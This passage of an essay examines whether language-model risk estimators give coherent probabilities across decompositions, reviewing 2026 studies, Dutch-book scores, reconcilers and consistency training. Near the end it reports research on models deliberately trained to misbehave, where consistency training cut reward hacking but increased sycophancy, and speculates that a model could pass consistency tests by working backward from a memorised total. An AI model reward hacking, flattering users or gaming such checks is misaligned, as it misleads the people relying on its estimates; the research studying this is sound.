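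The tester can now ask for the probability of A and B in one question, and can also ask how likely a serious gap is when no dangerous system is in wide use. Given the estimator's 50% for A and 30% for B, an answer of 10% to the latter would fit the first order and 24% would fit the second. By Bayes' rule, the estimator's answers for A, B, and B given A imply an 83% probability of A given B, but it gave 60%, which is closer to its 50% for A alone. It may have given the gap too little weight as evidence that a dangerous system is in use.

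For the yearly hazards, rounding alone could explain the gap. A reported 1% could stand for 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the ten-year total between 4.9% and 14%. The tester should therefore first ask again for more precise answers. For the causes, rounding four answers to whole percentages can explain at most two of the six points. The tests with added detail and calendar splits can help identify the bias behind the rest.

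The direct answer is correct here and the errors are in the parts, but the direct answer looks wrong because all four recombined answers are above it. Raising it to 9% would shrink the largest residual from 0.76 to 0.32. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves more generally that, without assumptions about the other answers, inconsistency in a set can't be attributed to any given question. Finding the nearest coherent answers doesn't locate the error either, because those answers depend on the score. For the whole and its causes, the linear program moves the direct answer to 7.5%, while the arbitrage metric moves it to 8.4%.

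### What to report

No single score is enough, but a short report can give readers what they need to judge the disagreement for themselves:

- every question and every raw answer, with the precision the tester asked for and the number of answers of exactly 0 or 1
- the direct and recombined answers as percentages, with their ratio and the signed residual
- separate results for stages, periods and causes, with the number of parts in each, since pooling them can hide a bias that affects only one kind
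- the noise, the persistent residual and its interval, and the number of wordings and repetitions behind them
- the guaranteed profit for the whole set, with the limit on the stakes and the list of events
- any tolerance, fixed before the tester sees the answers, and how often the control sets exceed it

Such a report on the invented estimator might begin, "The direct answer is 6%, the recombined answers range from 7.2% to 12%, and the largest residual is −0.76, for the division by cause." A reader who needs one number for a decision would then know that the estimator's answers support anything from 6% to 12%.

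## How consistent are current models, and how much depends on how they are asked?

Researchers have run tests of this kind on real models, but with questions about textile plants, share prices and stock-market flotations instead of catastrophes. Earlier work had already shown that language models can give incoherent probabilities. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold in England, and found deviations from probability theory much like those of people. Larger models deviated less. The 2026 tests show how much newer models have improved and how much the result depends on how the tester asks.

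### The whole and its parts in separate calls

The test by Potash, from October 2026, comes closest to a decomposition test. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt says how often careful and careless sources are right, and gives each source's record. In separate calls, the model states how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the sources (a gazette) is to be careful, and how likely closure is if the gazette is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers are 30.7% for closure, 25.8% for a careful gazette, and 11.4% and 37.4% for closure in the two cases. They satisfy the law of total probability:

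(0.258 × 0.114) + (0.742 × 0.374) = 0.307.

The model's own answers must satisfy the same equation. Other items concern a faulty pump or a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are all true. Some prompts state every probability, and others use only words such as "usually".

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The residuals are in log-odds, and the last column covers the items where models did worst, which were the compound claims with purely verbal evidence:

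| Model | Average size of residual | Average gap in points | Persistent residual | Lean of direct answer | Average on hardest items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | not detected | +0.01 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | +0.08 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | not detected | +0.05 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | −0.11 | 0.64 |
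| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | not detected | −0.07 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | +0.14 | 0.80 |

If a model's direct answer is 6%, a residual of size 0.08 corresponds to a recombined answer of 5.6% or 6.5%, depending on its sign. A residual of size 0.37 corresponds to 4.2% or 8.5%, and a residual of −0.80 corresponds to 12.4%.

A persistent residual that was not detected may still exist, because the estimates of persistence rest on only 83 cases and some of the intervals are wide. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its average one because the persistent figure gives extra weight to large gaps, and the model was consistently wrong on a few items while being almost exactly coherent on most.

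Models handled simple calculations well. When the prompt gave every number, no model's average residual on these items exceeded 0.055. Residuals were larger when a model had to turn words into probabilities and combine several uncertain claims. Estimating the risk of a staged catastrophe requires much the same thing, so the last column is probably a better guide to consistency on that task than the overall average.

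Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than their recombined ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. The parts therefore exceeded the whole for only some models, although psychologists' findings about unpacking might lead a tester to expect this every time. Even for a single model, a fixed correction would achieve little, since this tendency was usually small compared with the variation between items.

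Longer reasoning didn't make models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent and used about 400 and 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900 and came third. Because these models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a single model. The wording that drew more reasoning produced answers that were no more or less coherent. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models with reasoning off and on in games of Twenty Questions, and their updates were much closer to what Bayes' rule required with it on. Perhaps models need some reasoning to be coherent, but more of it adds little.

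Two models made an unusual mistake on a question about batteries. Asked what share would keep their capacity if every battery were charged slowly, DeepSeek answered 67%, the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answers to the parts of the question implied 60.5%. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

The opposite mistake, reading "given" as "if someone caused", would change the result in the running example. Given that the safeguards have a serious gap, the probability that a dangerous system is in wide use is 75%, because such systems make gaps more common. If someone opened a gap on purpose, the probability would stay at 50%, assuming that gaps don't themselves encourage anyone to use such systems. An estimator that made this mistake would answer 50% instead of 75%, and its recombined answer would be 4% instead of 6%.

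Because the correct answers were known, Potash could also check whether incoherent answers were less accurate. Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of that link is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the gap was large, Gemini's direct answer was usually less accurate than its recombined one, while the reverse was usually true for Haiku and DeepSeek. A large residual is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's answers, but it doesn't reliably show which of the two is more accurate.

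For every model, the recombined answer was closer to the truth less than half the time over all items. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (2026) found a different pattern when it split populations, rather than futures, into finer and finer groups. It asked frontier models about each group and weighted the answers to get a figure for the whole population. The models often broke the law of total probability, but when they answered in the role of people from each group, the recombined figure was often closer to real human data than the direct one. As a hypothetical example, a model might estimate fairly well how students and retired farmers would each answer a survey question, yet misjudge the national average.

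*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* calls this the macro fallacy, and suggests that models have knowledge about the groups that they don't reliably use when estimating the whole. That could explain why Potash's result differs. A question about a subgroup can bring out knowledge that the direct question doesn't, but Potash's prompts already contained all the relevant information.

### A hundredfold range on share prices

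Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models in September 2026, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. They gave each model a company's last 60 daily share returns, without naming the company, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges or in some combination of them. They asked each of the resulting 14 questions in a separate session. The test covered 100 company-date pairs.

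Their score, the guaranteed Dutch-book profit, ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making a typical set of Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the required change is about 0.2 points, which is small but still about forty times what rounding could produce.

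The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, with lower being better. The accuracy and coherence rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The accuracy ranking calls for some caution because several models had training data from after the forecast dates and may have seen how the prices moved. This doesn't affect the coherence scores, since a model that remembered every price would be perfectly coherent.

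Questions that linked two companies or several days raised the incoherence score. More questions can only raise this score, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about single events and four about joint events. The joint events added up exactly to one of the single events only in the linked sets. GPT-OSS-120B's score was 0.001 higher on the linked sets for two companies and 0.002 higher for two days, and the second increase is as large as its whole score on the basic test. A linked set contains one more equation that the answers can break, and the model's answers did break it. Decompositions by stage or by period consist almost entirely of such links, so a good result on unlinked questions is weak evidence that a model's estimates will be consistent across them.

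The same model scored 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 on returns two, five and ten years ahead, between three and four times its score for the next day. Each question concerned a single trading day after the anniversary, so these questions don't test whether a model can divide a decade consistently.

### One prompt or many

When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence fell to about the size of a rounding error. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, but asking about two less closely related events increased it. Asking questions together seems to help when the relation between them is clear.

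*From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar contrast with forecasting questions, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on a review site. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B) answered sets of related questions, either in separate chats or in one dialogue. In separate chats, more than half the sets were open to a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. In one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to 1 set in 30 for Gemma. A set counts no matter how small its contradiction is, so the high rate for separate chats may include many small contradictions.

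Separate sessions and a single session measure different things, so consistent answers in a single session don't show that the models are coherent overall or that separate sessions are an unfair test. Separate sessions show whether the answers a model gives to different people could all come from one probability distribution. Each answer depends on the considerations that came up in that session, and the model can't adjust it to match its answers in other sessions.

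A joint prompt shows whether the model can recognise how the questions are related and apply the rule. The model can do this without a settled view of the risk by fitting its later answers to its earlier ones.

A tester can expose this by repeating the joint prompt in fresh sessions with the questions in a different order. If one session produces coherent estimates that total 6% and another produces coherent estimates that total 20%, the model can apply the rules of probability but has no stable estimate.

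Comparing separate and joint prompts also shows which estimate a model changes to make its answers consistent. Suppose a model's separate answers are 6% for the whole and 12% for the sum of the causes. If both become 6% in a joint prompt, the model has kept its total and lowered the sum of the causes, and if both become 12%, it has kept the sum and raised its total. Neither result shows which figure is right, but a model that always keeps its total may be repeating a number from its training data.

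Which setting matters more depends on how people will use the estimates. A government might have one office asking about misuse, another about loss of control and a third about the total, each in its own chat. Testing in separate sessions shows whether those answers would be consistent. For an analyst who requests a complete event tree at once, the more relevant test asks for all the estimates together.

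Some systems don't benefit from being asked related questions together. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked it ten logically related questions about each of 160 short texts, both in separate requests and in a single one. Under both methods, its probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 100% by an average of 6.4 points. This may be because a model that produces no text can't use one answer when producing the next, but TypeSafe hasn't published the design, so this is a guess.

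### Remarks that should make no difference

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. In some notes, the person mentioned having drunk coffee that morning, a phone battery at 70%, fear about the share price, or optimism about it. In another, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the seven notes increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The gut-feeling and optimism notes had the largest effects, and in the worst cases the incoherence score rose about tenfold.

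The same note accompanied all 14 questions, so the model wasn't reacting to different information in different sessions. Moving every answer towards the same number can make them incoherent. Suppose, for illustration, that the mention of 70% moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. An estimate of 30% for an event would rise to 34%, while the estimate for its complement would stay at 70%, so the two would add up to 104%.

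The effect on the running example would be larger. The direct answer would rise from 6% to 12.4%, while the three stages would become 52%, 34% and 43%, which multiply to 7.6%. The estimator would then look inconsistent, although it had made the same small error in every answer. Background text can therefore distort a consistency test even when every question includes the same text.

Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Incoherence fell when the prompt included a count of how often past returns had landed in each range. It rose a little when the prompt named the company, and considerably when it also included a news headline. It also rose considerably when the prompt set out a sensible forecasting procedure. To stay coherent, a forecaster that changes one answer after reading a headline has to change the related answers to match. Questions about AI catastrophes often come with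 a page of background or an anxious remark, so a tester should ask them with and without these additions.

Averaging repeated answers made only a modest difference. For this model, 95% of the answers were identical in all five attempts, so there was little noise to remove.

### One specialist for each part

AI agents often divide a problem among several models, whose answers can also be inconsistent with each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of asking whether infrastructure, model labs, applications or everything else would produce the largest stock-market flotation by an American AI startup in 2026. Four specialist models each estimated the probability for one sector without seeing the other three, and their estimates added up to 250%. The nearest set of estimates that adds up to 100% would be lower by an average of 37.5 percentage points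 per sector.

That was an extreme case, but smaller gaps were common. In the main experiment, Kotawala randomly assigned each outcome of a question to one of four mid-range models. Each model's set of answers had already been adjusted to be coherent, so any gap came from mixing the sets. Of the questions with a list of exclusive outcomes, 94% had a gap. A later run used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off. The average distance from a coherent set fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the combinations still had a gap.

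Some of this is disagreement between models, which doesn't show whether any one of them is consistent. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, the average distance on such lists was 0.058. The sample was smaller, but the result suggests that about half of the problem remained when a single model supplied every answer.

Showing the specialists the whole problem helped only partly. On 20 questions, Kotawala told them the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other specialists' answers. The average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.30. Results improved on 16 questions and got worse on three.

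A possible reason is that each specialist could change only its own answer. Suppose four specialists each say 62.5%, for a total of 250%. The other three figures already add up to more than 100%, so a specialist that accepted them would have to answer zero. If all four did this, the total would fall from 250% to zero. A single model responsible for the total avoids this problem. In another version, a strong reasoning model could consult the specialists before submitting the complete set, and it left no gap in any of 200 attempts.

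The lesson applies to a risk assessment that assigns misuse scenarios to one agent and loss-of-control scenarios to another. The sum of their estimates could be meaningless even if each agent is perfectly consistent on its own part.

### The form of the answer

Li and colleagues also compared ways of asking for the same probability. Each text in their test had exactly one of three labels. For instance, a sentence might support a claim, contradict it or do neither. They asked yes/no questions about each label and a multiple-choice question about all three. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning switched off.

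| What they measured | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three yes/no probabilities | 100% | 114% | 71% |
| Average gap between yes/no and multiple-choice answers for the same label | 0 points | 9 points | 13 points |
| Average error when a statement and its negation should sum to 100% | 0 points | 6 points | 29 points |

Jev's pattern resembles the one in the heart-attack study, but it matches human judgment only in part. Support theory predicts that unpacking "not Z" into "X or Y" raises its judged probability, yet both models gave the unpacked version a lower one, by 5 points for Jev and 6 for Qwen.

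The figures for Qwen come from the probability it assigned to the first word of its answer. When it wrote the probability out as a number, the average error on negations fell from 29 points to 12, and the pairs went from adding up to less than 100% to adding up to slightly more. The same model can therefore look incoherent in opposite directions, depending on how the tester obtains its probabilities.

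This matters when dividing a catastrophe by cause, where it is natural to ask a yes/no question about the whole and a multiple-choice question about the causes. The change of format alone could then produce a gap of several points. Even after the yes/no answers were scaled to add up to 100%, the two formats differed by about 9 points for both models. It is safer to use one format throughout and to treat a change of format as a separate control.

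The answer scale can matter far more than any of this, at least for very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which presents its long-run tournament on such risks in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000). Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

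The same group's answers for extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, differ by a factor of 750,000, or about 13.6 in log-odds, while the least coherent model in Potash's test had an average residual of 0.37. The follow-up changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. The respondents were also members of the public, and people who work on such risks professionally may well be more consistent. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about treating the 5% answer as a measurement.

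A scale effect like this could mislead a decomposition test. The direct question and the questions about causes all concern small probabilities, so a "1 in X" scale might lower all of those answers and leave them roughly in agreement. The stages have middling probabilities, such as 50% or 30%, which the scale would probably affect much less. The tester would then see the direct and cause-based estimates agree on a tiny risk while the stages still multiplied to 6%, and might conclude that the stage estimates were wrong. To check for this effect, the tester can ask every question as a percentage, as "1 in X" and as a number of futures out of a million, with and without examples.

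### Rare and disputed events

None of these studies had a model estimate the probability of one catastrophe by stage, by period and by cause, and then compared the totals. Kauk's survey of 241 models is the closest in subject, but it collected only estimates for the catastrophe as a whole.

The warnings about method seem likely to carry over, because they don't depend on the questions being about share prices or textile plants. A model can still give inconsistent answers in separate sessions, a common bias still affects the whole and its parts differently, and mixing formats can still create a gap. It is probably also still true that a good result for one model is little evidence about another. Whether the models would rank in the same order is less clear, since Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that their ranking holds even when the same questions are asked in a different way.

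The size of the gaps is much harder to transfer to low probabilities. Potash kept the correct answers between 10% and 90%, and most of the share-price questions also concerned fairly ordinary events. Claude Opus 5.5's average gap was 1.9 percentage points, or 0.12 in log-odds. If the direct answer were 1%, a gap of 1.9 points could mean a recombined answer of 2.9%, but a gap of 0.12 in log-odds would mean only about 1.1%. Both figures describe the same mid-range results, and no test here shows which holds at low probabilities.

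The prompts also gave the models more evidence than they would have for a catastrophe, in the form of track records, inspection logs or 60 days of returns. A question about an AI disaster in the next decade doesn't specify what counts as evidence, so a model may use different evidence when asked about safeguards than when asked about deaths. Such questions resemble Potash's verbal items, on which most models did worse, so the gaps could well be larger.

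Models could look more consistent than they are if they remember published estimates of AI risk. Some of these estimates include a whole decomposition as well as a total, such as Carlsmith's six stages and overall figure of 5%. A model that remembered all these numbers could pass a test on those stages in separate sessions without making any estimates of its own. A tester can guard against this by using a threshold, an end date and a set of stages for which nobody has published numbers.

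## Does a consistent estimator give better estimates?

An estimator doesn't need to remember a whole published decomposition to pass a consistency test. It could remember a single number and work out the rest. Suppose it has read that the probability of an AI disaster is 10%. It can take the six basic outcomes of the running example, scale the two that contain the disaster so that they add up to 10%, scale the other four to 90%, and answer every question from the result. Here are two such estimators beside the correct answers:

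| Question | Memorised 1% | Correct | Memorised 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system in wide use (A) | 47.3% | 50% | 52.1% |
| Serious gap (B), given A | 22.1% | 30% | 35.7% |
| Disaster (C), given A and B | 9.5% | 40% | 53.7% |
| Product of the stages | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Hazard, 2027–2031 | 0.33% | 2% | 3.3% |
| Hazard, 2032–2036 | 0.67% | 4.08% | 6.9% |
| Total over both periods | 1% | 6% | 10% |

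Every column is coherent, so all the residuals are zero and no Dutch book exists. The same method produces a coherent column for any figure between 0% and 100%. The answers in a coherent set can therefore all be wrong, even though an incoherent set must contain at least one wrong answer.

Coherence does make a wrong total easier to challenge, though. The estimator that memorised 1% must assign a probability of only 9.5% to disaster when a dangerous system meets a serious gap. Someone with evidence about that stage could dispute the figure, and therefore the total.

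We can't determine by logic alone whether more consistent models are also more accurate. Researchers have studied this using questions whose answers they could look up.

### Do more consistent models forecast better?

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For n questions with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes Yᵢ (1 for yes, 0 for no), it is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)².

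A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster answers q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. But the score penalizes large relative errors on rare events very little. A forecaster that answers 0.6% when the truth is 6% adds only 0.054², or about 0.003, to its expected score.

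In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with consistency violations for forecasters built from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models of 2024. They used two sets of questions (from forecasting sites and from news articles) and scored violations with both the arbitrage and the frequentist metric. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

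| Check | Range of the four correlations |
|---|---|
| Two stages | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| Three stages | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Causes with a priority rule | 0.20 to 0.77 |
| One event implies another | 0.21 to 0.52 |
| Overlapping causes, as an equation | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| An event and its negation | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.49 to 0.85 |

The checks built on stages did best, which is encouraging for decomposition tests. But there were ten checks and few forecasters, so some of the difference between checks is probably luck.

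Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. Their data allow a rough test of this. The models' error rates on a multiple-choice exam in college subjects correlated with the Brier score at 0.38 for the news questions and 0.55 for the others. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly, at 0.49 to 0.66 for the news questions and 0.62 to 0.85 for the others. Consistency therefore seems to provide some information about forecasting that general ability doesn't, although an exam score is a crude measure of ability.

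A study of quiz questions comes closer to the comparison of direct and recombined answers. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) asked twelve models the same questions directly and in two steps, and measured how often the final answers agreed. For example, "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" becomes "Who was President when World War 2 ended?", followed by a question about the wife of whichever person the model names. On each of four sets of 403 to 625 questions, the models whose direct and two-step answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94.

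Asking the same question ten times and counting how often the answers matched did about as well as checking agreement between the two routes on two of the question sets (0.93 and 0.87), but much worse on the other two (0.43 and 0.46). A model can repeat the same mistake ten times, but its answer by the two-step route may contradict that mistake. For five reasoning models, agreement among repeated answers was the better single predictor of a correct answer, but agreement between the two routes still added information on three of the four question sets.

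These quizzes have known answers, mostly names, dates or numbers. Two routes seldom lead to the same wrong name by accident, so agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct. Wrong probabilities can agree much more easily, especially if both come from one memorized figure. The correlation also held in one quiz set of yes/no questions, where wrong answers coincide easily. That weakens the objection a little, but those questions still had factual answers that the model could have learned.

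A difference in ability could also explain much of the correlation across models. The ranking by Andrews and Sarkar, in which coherence and accuracy nearly coincided, can't rule this out because it compares different models. Potash found that inconsistency also marks errors within each of the seven models tested, though part of the link was automatic. Within a model, the hardest questions probably produce both the errors and the inconsistencies. Inconsistency can therefore help show which answers to distrust, but removing it wouldn't necessarily remove the error.

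Paleka and colleagues tried removing the inconsistency. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes related questions, gets forecasts for all of them from GPT-4o-mini, and returns the answer given by the arbitrage calculation. It became more consistent on the checks they targeted, most of all on negation, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Even on a targeted check, it wasn't perfectly consistent. If the base model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three successive rewordings of a question, averaging each with the next produces about 55% and 65%, which still differ.

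### What to do when the answers disagree

Suppose an estimator gives 6% for the disaster and 4%, 5% and 3% for its main causes, as in the scoring example. The tester then has two totals, 6% and 12%, and could keep either one, average them or try to reconcile them.

I don't think either the direct estimate or the one recombined from its parts should be trusted as a general rule. I would trust the recombined estimate more if the parts draw on knowledge that the direct question leaves unused, and the direct estimate more if one of the parts is hard to estimate. On the items where DeepSeek V4-Pro was most inconsistent in Potash's test, its probabilities for the hidden condition were off by 1.06 in log-odds, compared with 0.63 for its probabilities given that condition. Recombining the answers carried the larger error into the total.

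Averaging the two totals gives 9%. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the two squared errors, so averaging is at least as good as choosing one total at random. If the truth is 6%, the squared error is 9 (in squared percentage points) for the average and 18 on average for a random choice. But averaging helps little if both totals are wrong in the same direction.

Another mechanical method is projection, which moves the whole set of answers to the nearest coherent set. If distance is measured by squared differences, the result is the same set as in the scoring example, with 7.5% for the whole and 2.5%, 3.5% and 1.5% for the causes. The correct answers are 6%, 2%, 3% and 1%, so projection reduces the total squared error from 12 to 3, but it also changes the direct answer from the correct 6% to 7.5%.

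Moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set is guaranteed to reduce total error if the rules only add or compare probabilities. The coherent sets then form a convex region, meaning that the midpoint between any two is also coherent. Moving to the nearest point in that region brings the answers closer to every point in it, including the true probabilities, which are themselves coherent. The guarantee applies to the set as a whole, so a single answer can get worse.

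It doesn't apply to stages, because the average of two coherent sets of estimates can be incoherent when the overall probability is a product. For example, two stages at 20% with an overall probability of 4% are coherent, and so are two stages at 100% with an overall probability of 100%. Averaging the two sets gives stages of 60% and an overall probability of 52%, but the product of the stages is 36%.

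In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan and colleagues tested such remedies on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search, for questions released between May and July 2026. Their own method is a reconciler, a mid-sized open model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) that they fine-tuned on questions that had already resolved. It reads all the questions in a related set, along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and produces new forecasts. The training gave about equal weight to the Brier score, the squared distance from the original forecasts, and a penalty for inconsistency.

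| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums | Change in violations of nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The Brier score here covers only the original questions, not the related ones the team generated, so projection was not guaranteed to improve it.

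The simple request, which gave GPT-5.1 the questions, forecasts and rules but not the reasoning, produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the originals. When the team gave GPT-5.1 the reasoning and the reconciler's prompt, without any training, its Brier score improved by 5.8%, but the forecasts stayed nearly as inconsistent as the originals. Without the reasoning, the trained reconciler's improvement shrank to 2.7%, no better than projection.

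Reasoning would help a reconciler see why forecasts conflict. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a candidate gets a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The reasoning might show that one forecast considered how the party chooses its nominee and the other considered the economy, and a good reconciler would use both. In a risk test, the reasoning might show that the direct answer of 6% came from a survey while the estimates for the causes came from an analysis of safeguards.

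However, the penalty for inconsistency didn't make the reconciler more accurate. The Brier score improved by 9.3% with the penalty and 9.7% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The improvement was still 8.9% when the model saw ten forecasts of one question instead of forecasts of related questions. Most of the gain seems to have come from learning, on questions with known outcomes, how to judge the reasoning. The penalty did make the estimates much more consistent with no visible loss of accuracy, which is worthwhile if people must act on them.

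The same improvement appears in the forecasts for questions and their negations. A coherent forecaster gets the same Brier score on a question and on its negation, because the two errors have the same size. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. Reconciliation lowered these scores to 0.138 and 0.141.

A reconciler for catastrophic risk would have to learn from ordinary questions, since there are no resolved catastrophes to train on. Its skill at judging arguments about elections and share prices might carry over to arguments about AI safeguards, but nobody has tested this. The question sets also didn't cover stages, so the results provide no evidence about them.

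### Training a model to be consistent

A developer could also train consistency into the estimator itself. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so a model that gives 6% in one conversation and 12% in another pays no price for the contradiction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring groups of related answers together. In one version, training maximises

L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

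where θ stands for the model's parameters. L rewards good individual answers, φ rewards answers y₁ to yₙ that fit together as the questions x₁ to xₙ require, E is the average over the model's possible answers, and λ sets the weight on consistency. For a risk estimator, φ could be minus the squared residual.

Without the first term, a risk estimator could earn a perfect score by answering 0% to every question, because the stages would multiply to zero and the causes would add up to zero. Those answers would fail a negation check, which also asks for the probability of no disaster and requires the two probabilities to add up to 100%. Always answering 50% passes the negation check but fails on stages, since three stages at 50% multiply to 12.5%. Mixing different kinds of check therefore rules out the crudest solutions, and Pres and colleagues want ordinary training to deal with the rest.

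They hope that training models on some consistency relations will teach them to respect others, just as training on instructions taught models to follow kinds of instruction that weren't in the training data. This is only a proposal. The ArbitrageForecaster didn't improve on other checks, but that isn't strong evidence against the proposal, because the system adjusts a model's answers without training the model.

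The non-profit LawZero makes consistency part of a more ambitious design called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad starting view on a fixed body of data. The training objective is zero for the posterior and positive for anything else. Because the posterior is a single probability distribution, a Predictor that reached it would give the same total under every equivalent decomposition.

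The Predictor can estimate a probability directly, or it can average over explanatory statements that another component, the Explainer, generates. If the Explainer generated "the safeguards have a serious gap", the Predictor would use the law of total probability to combine its estimates for the cases where that statement is true and where it is false. In the running example, this gives (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0) = 0.06. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

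The design also addresses the memorised figure. The training data would record a published estimate as a fact about its source ("this survey reported 10%"), and the Predictor would judge separately whether the estimate is true. It would then try to explain why the survey reported 10% instead of copying the number as its own estimate.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior itself can be wrong if the prior is poor or there are too few data, and data on AI catastrophes are scarce. They set out requirements and arguments for the design but report no results from a trained system.

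*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training a model on its own outputs works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well. That condition may well hold for arithmetic or football, but nobody can check whether it holds for a catastrophe that has never happened.

A reward for agreement also does not specify which answer should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that the rules they state match what they do. A model that breaks its own rule can become consistent by changing its behaviour or by relaxing the rule. Similarly, an estimator that gives totals of 6% and 12% could change both answers to either figure and get the same reward.

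In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) show that training a model to be consistent can make some faults worse. They applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 open models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The most effective methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem) more often than it reduced it. They suggest that pressure for consistency suppresses intermittent faults and strengthens stable ones.

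If risk estimates behave the same way, training would reduce errors that vary from question to question, such as an overestimate that appears only when the tester splits the disaster into causes. But it could reinforce a memorised total, which is the same in every session. The analogy is worrying but limited, because the experiment concerned behaviour rather than probabilities.

A model trained for consistency may also learn to pass the test without making better estimates. The easiest way to score well may be to recall a total and work backward from it, as the estimators in the first table do. Consistency would then no longer indicate accuracy, even though it did in models that weren't trained for it. Bottman and colleagues recommend using their measure as one signal among several, not as a training target on its own.

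Keeping some kinds of decomposition out of training is a partial remedy. A developer could train on stages and periods, then test on causes, or on mixtures such as stages for the first five years and causes for the next five. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random for each question, or training an opponent to write the checks the forecaster is most likely to fail. A model that has learned only a trick for one format should do badly on these tests.

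They also expect that a model could hardly pass many kinds of consistency check without a consistent picture of the world. I find that plausible, and it is the best reply to the worry that the model will only learn to pass the test. But an estimator whose picture is consistent and includes one wrong number will also pass every new kind of decomposition check. Correcting that number requires training on evidence from outside the model, such as resolved forecasts or data about one of the stages.

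### When the estimator's concepts differ from ours

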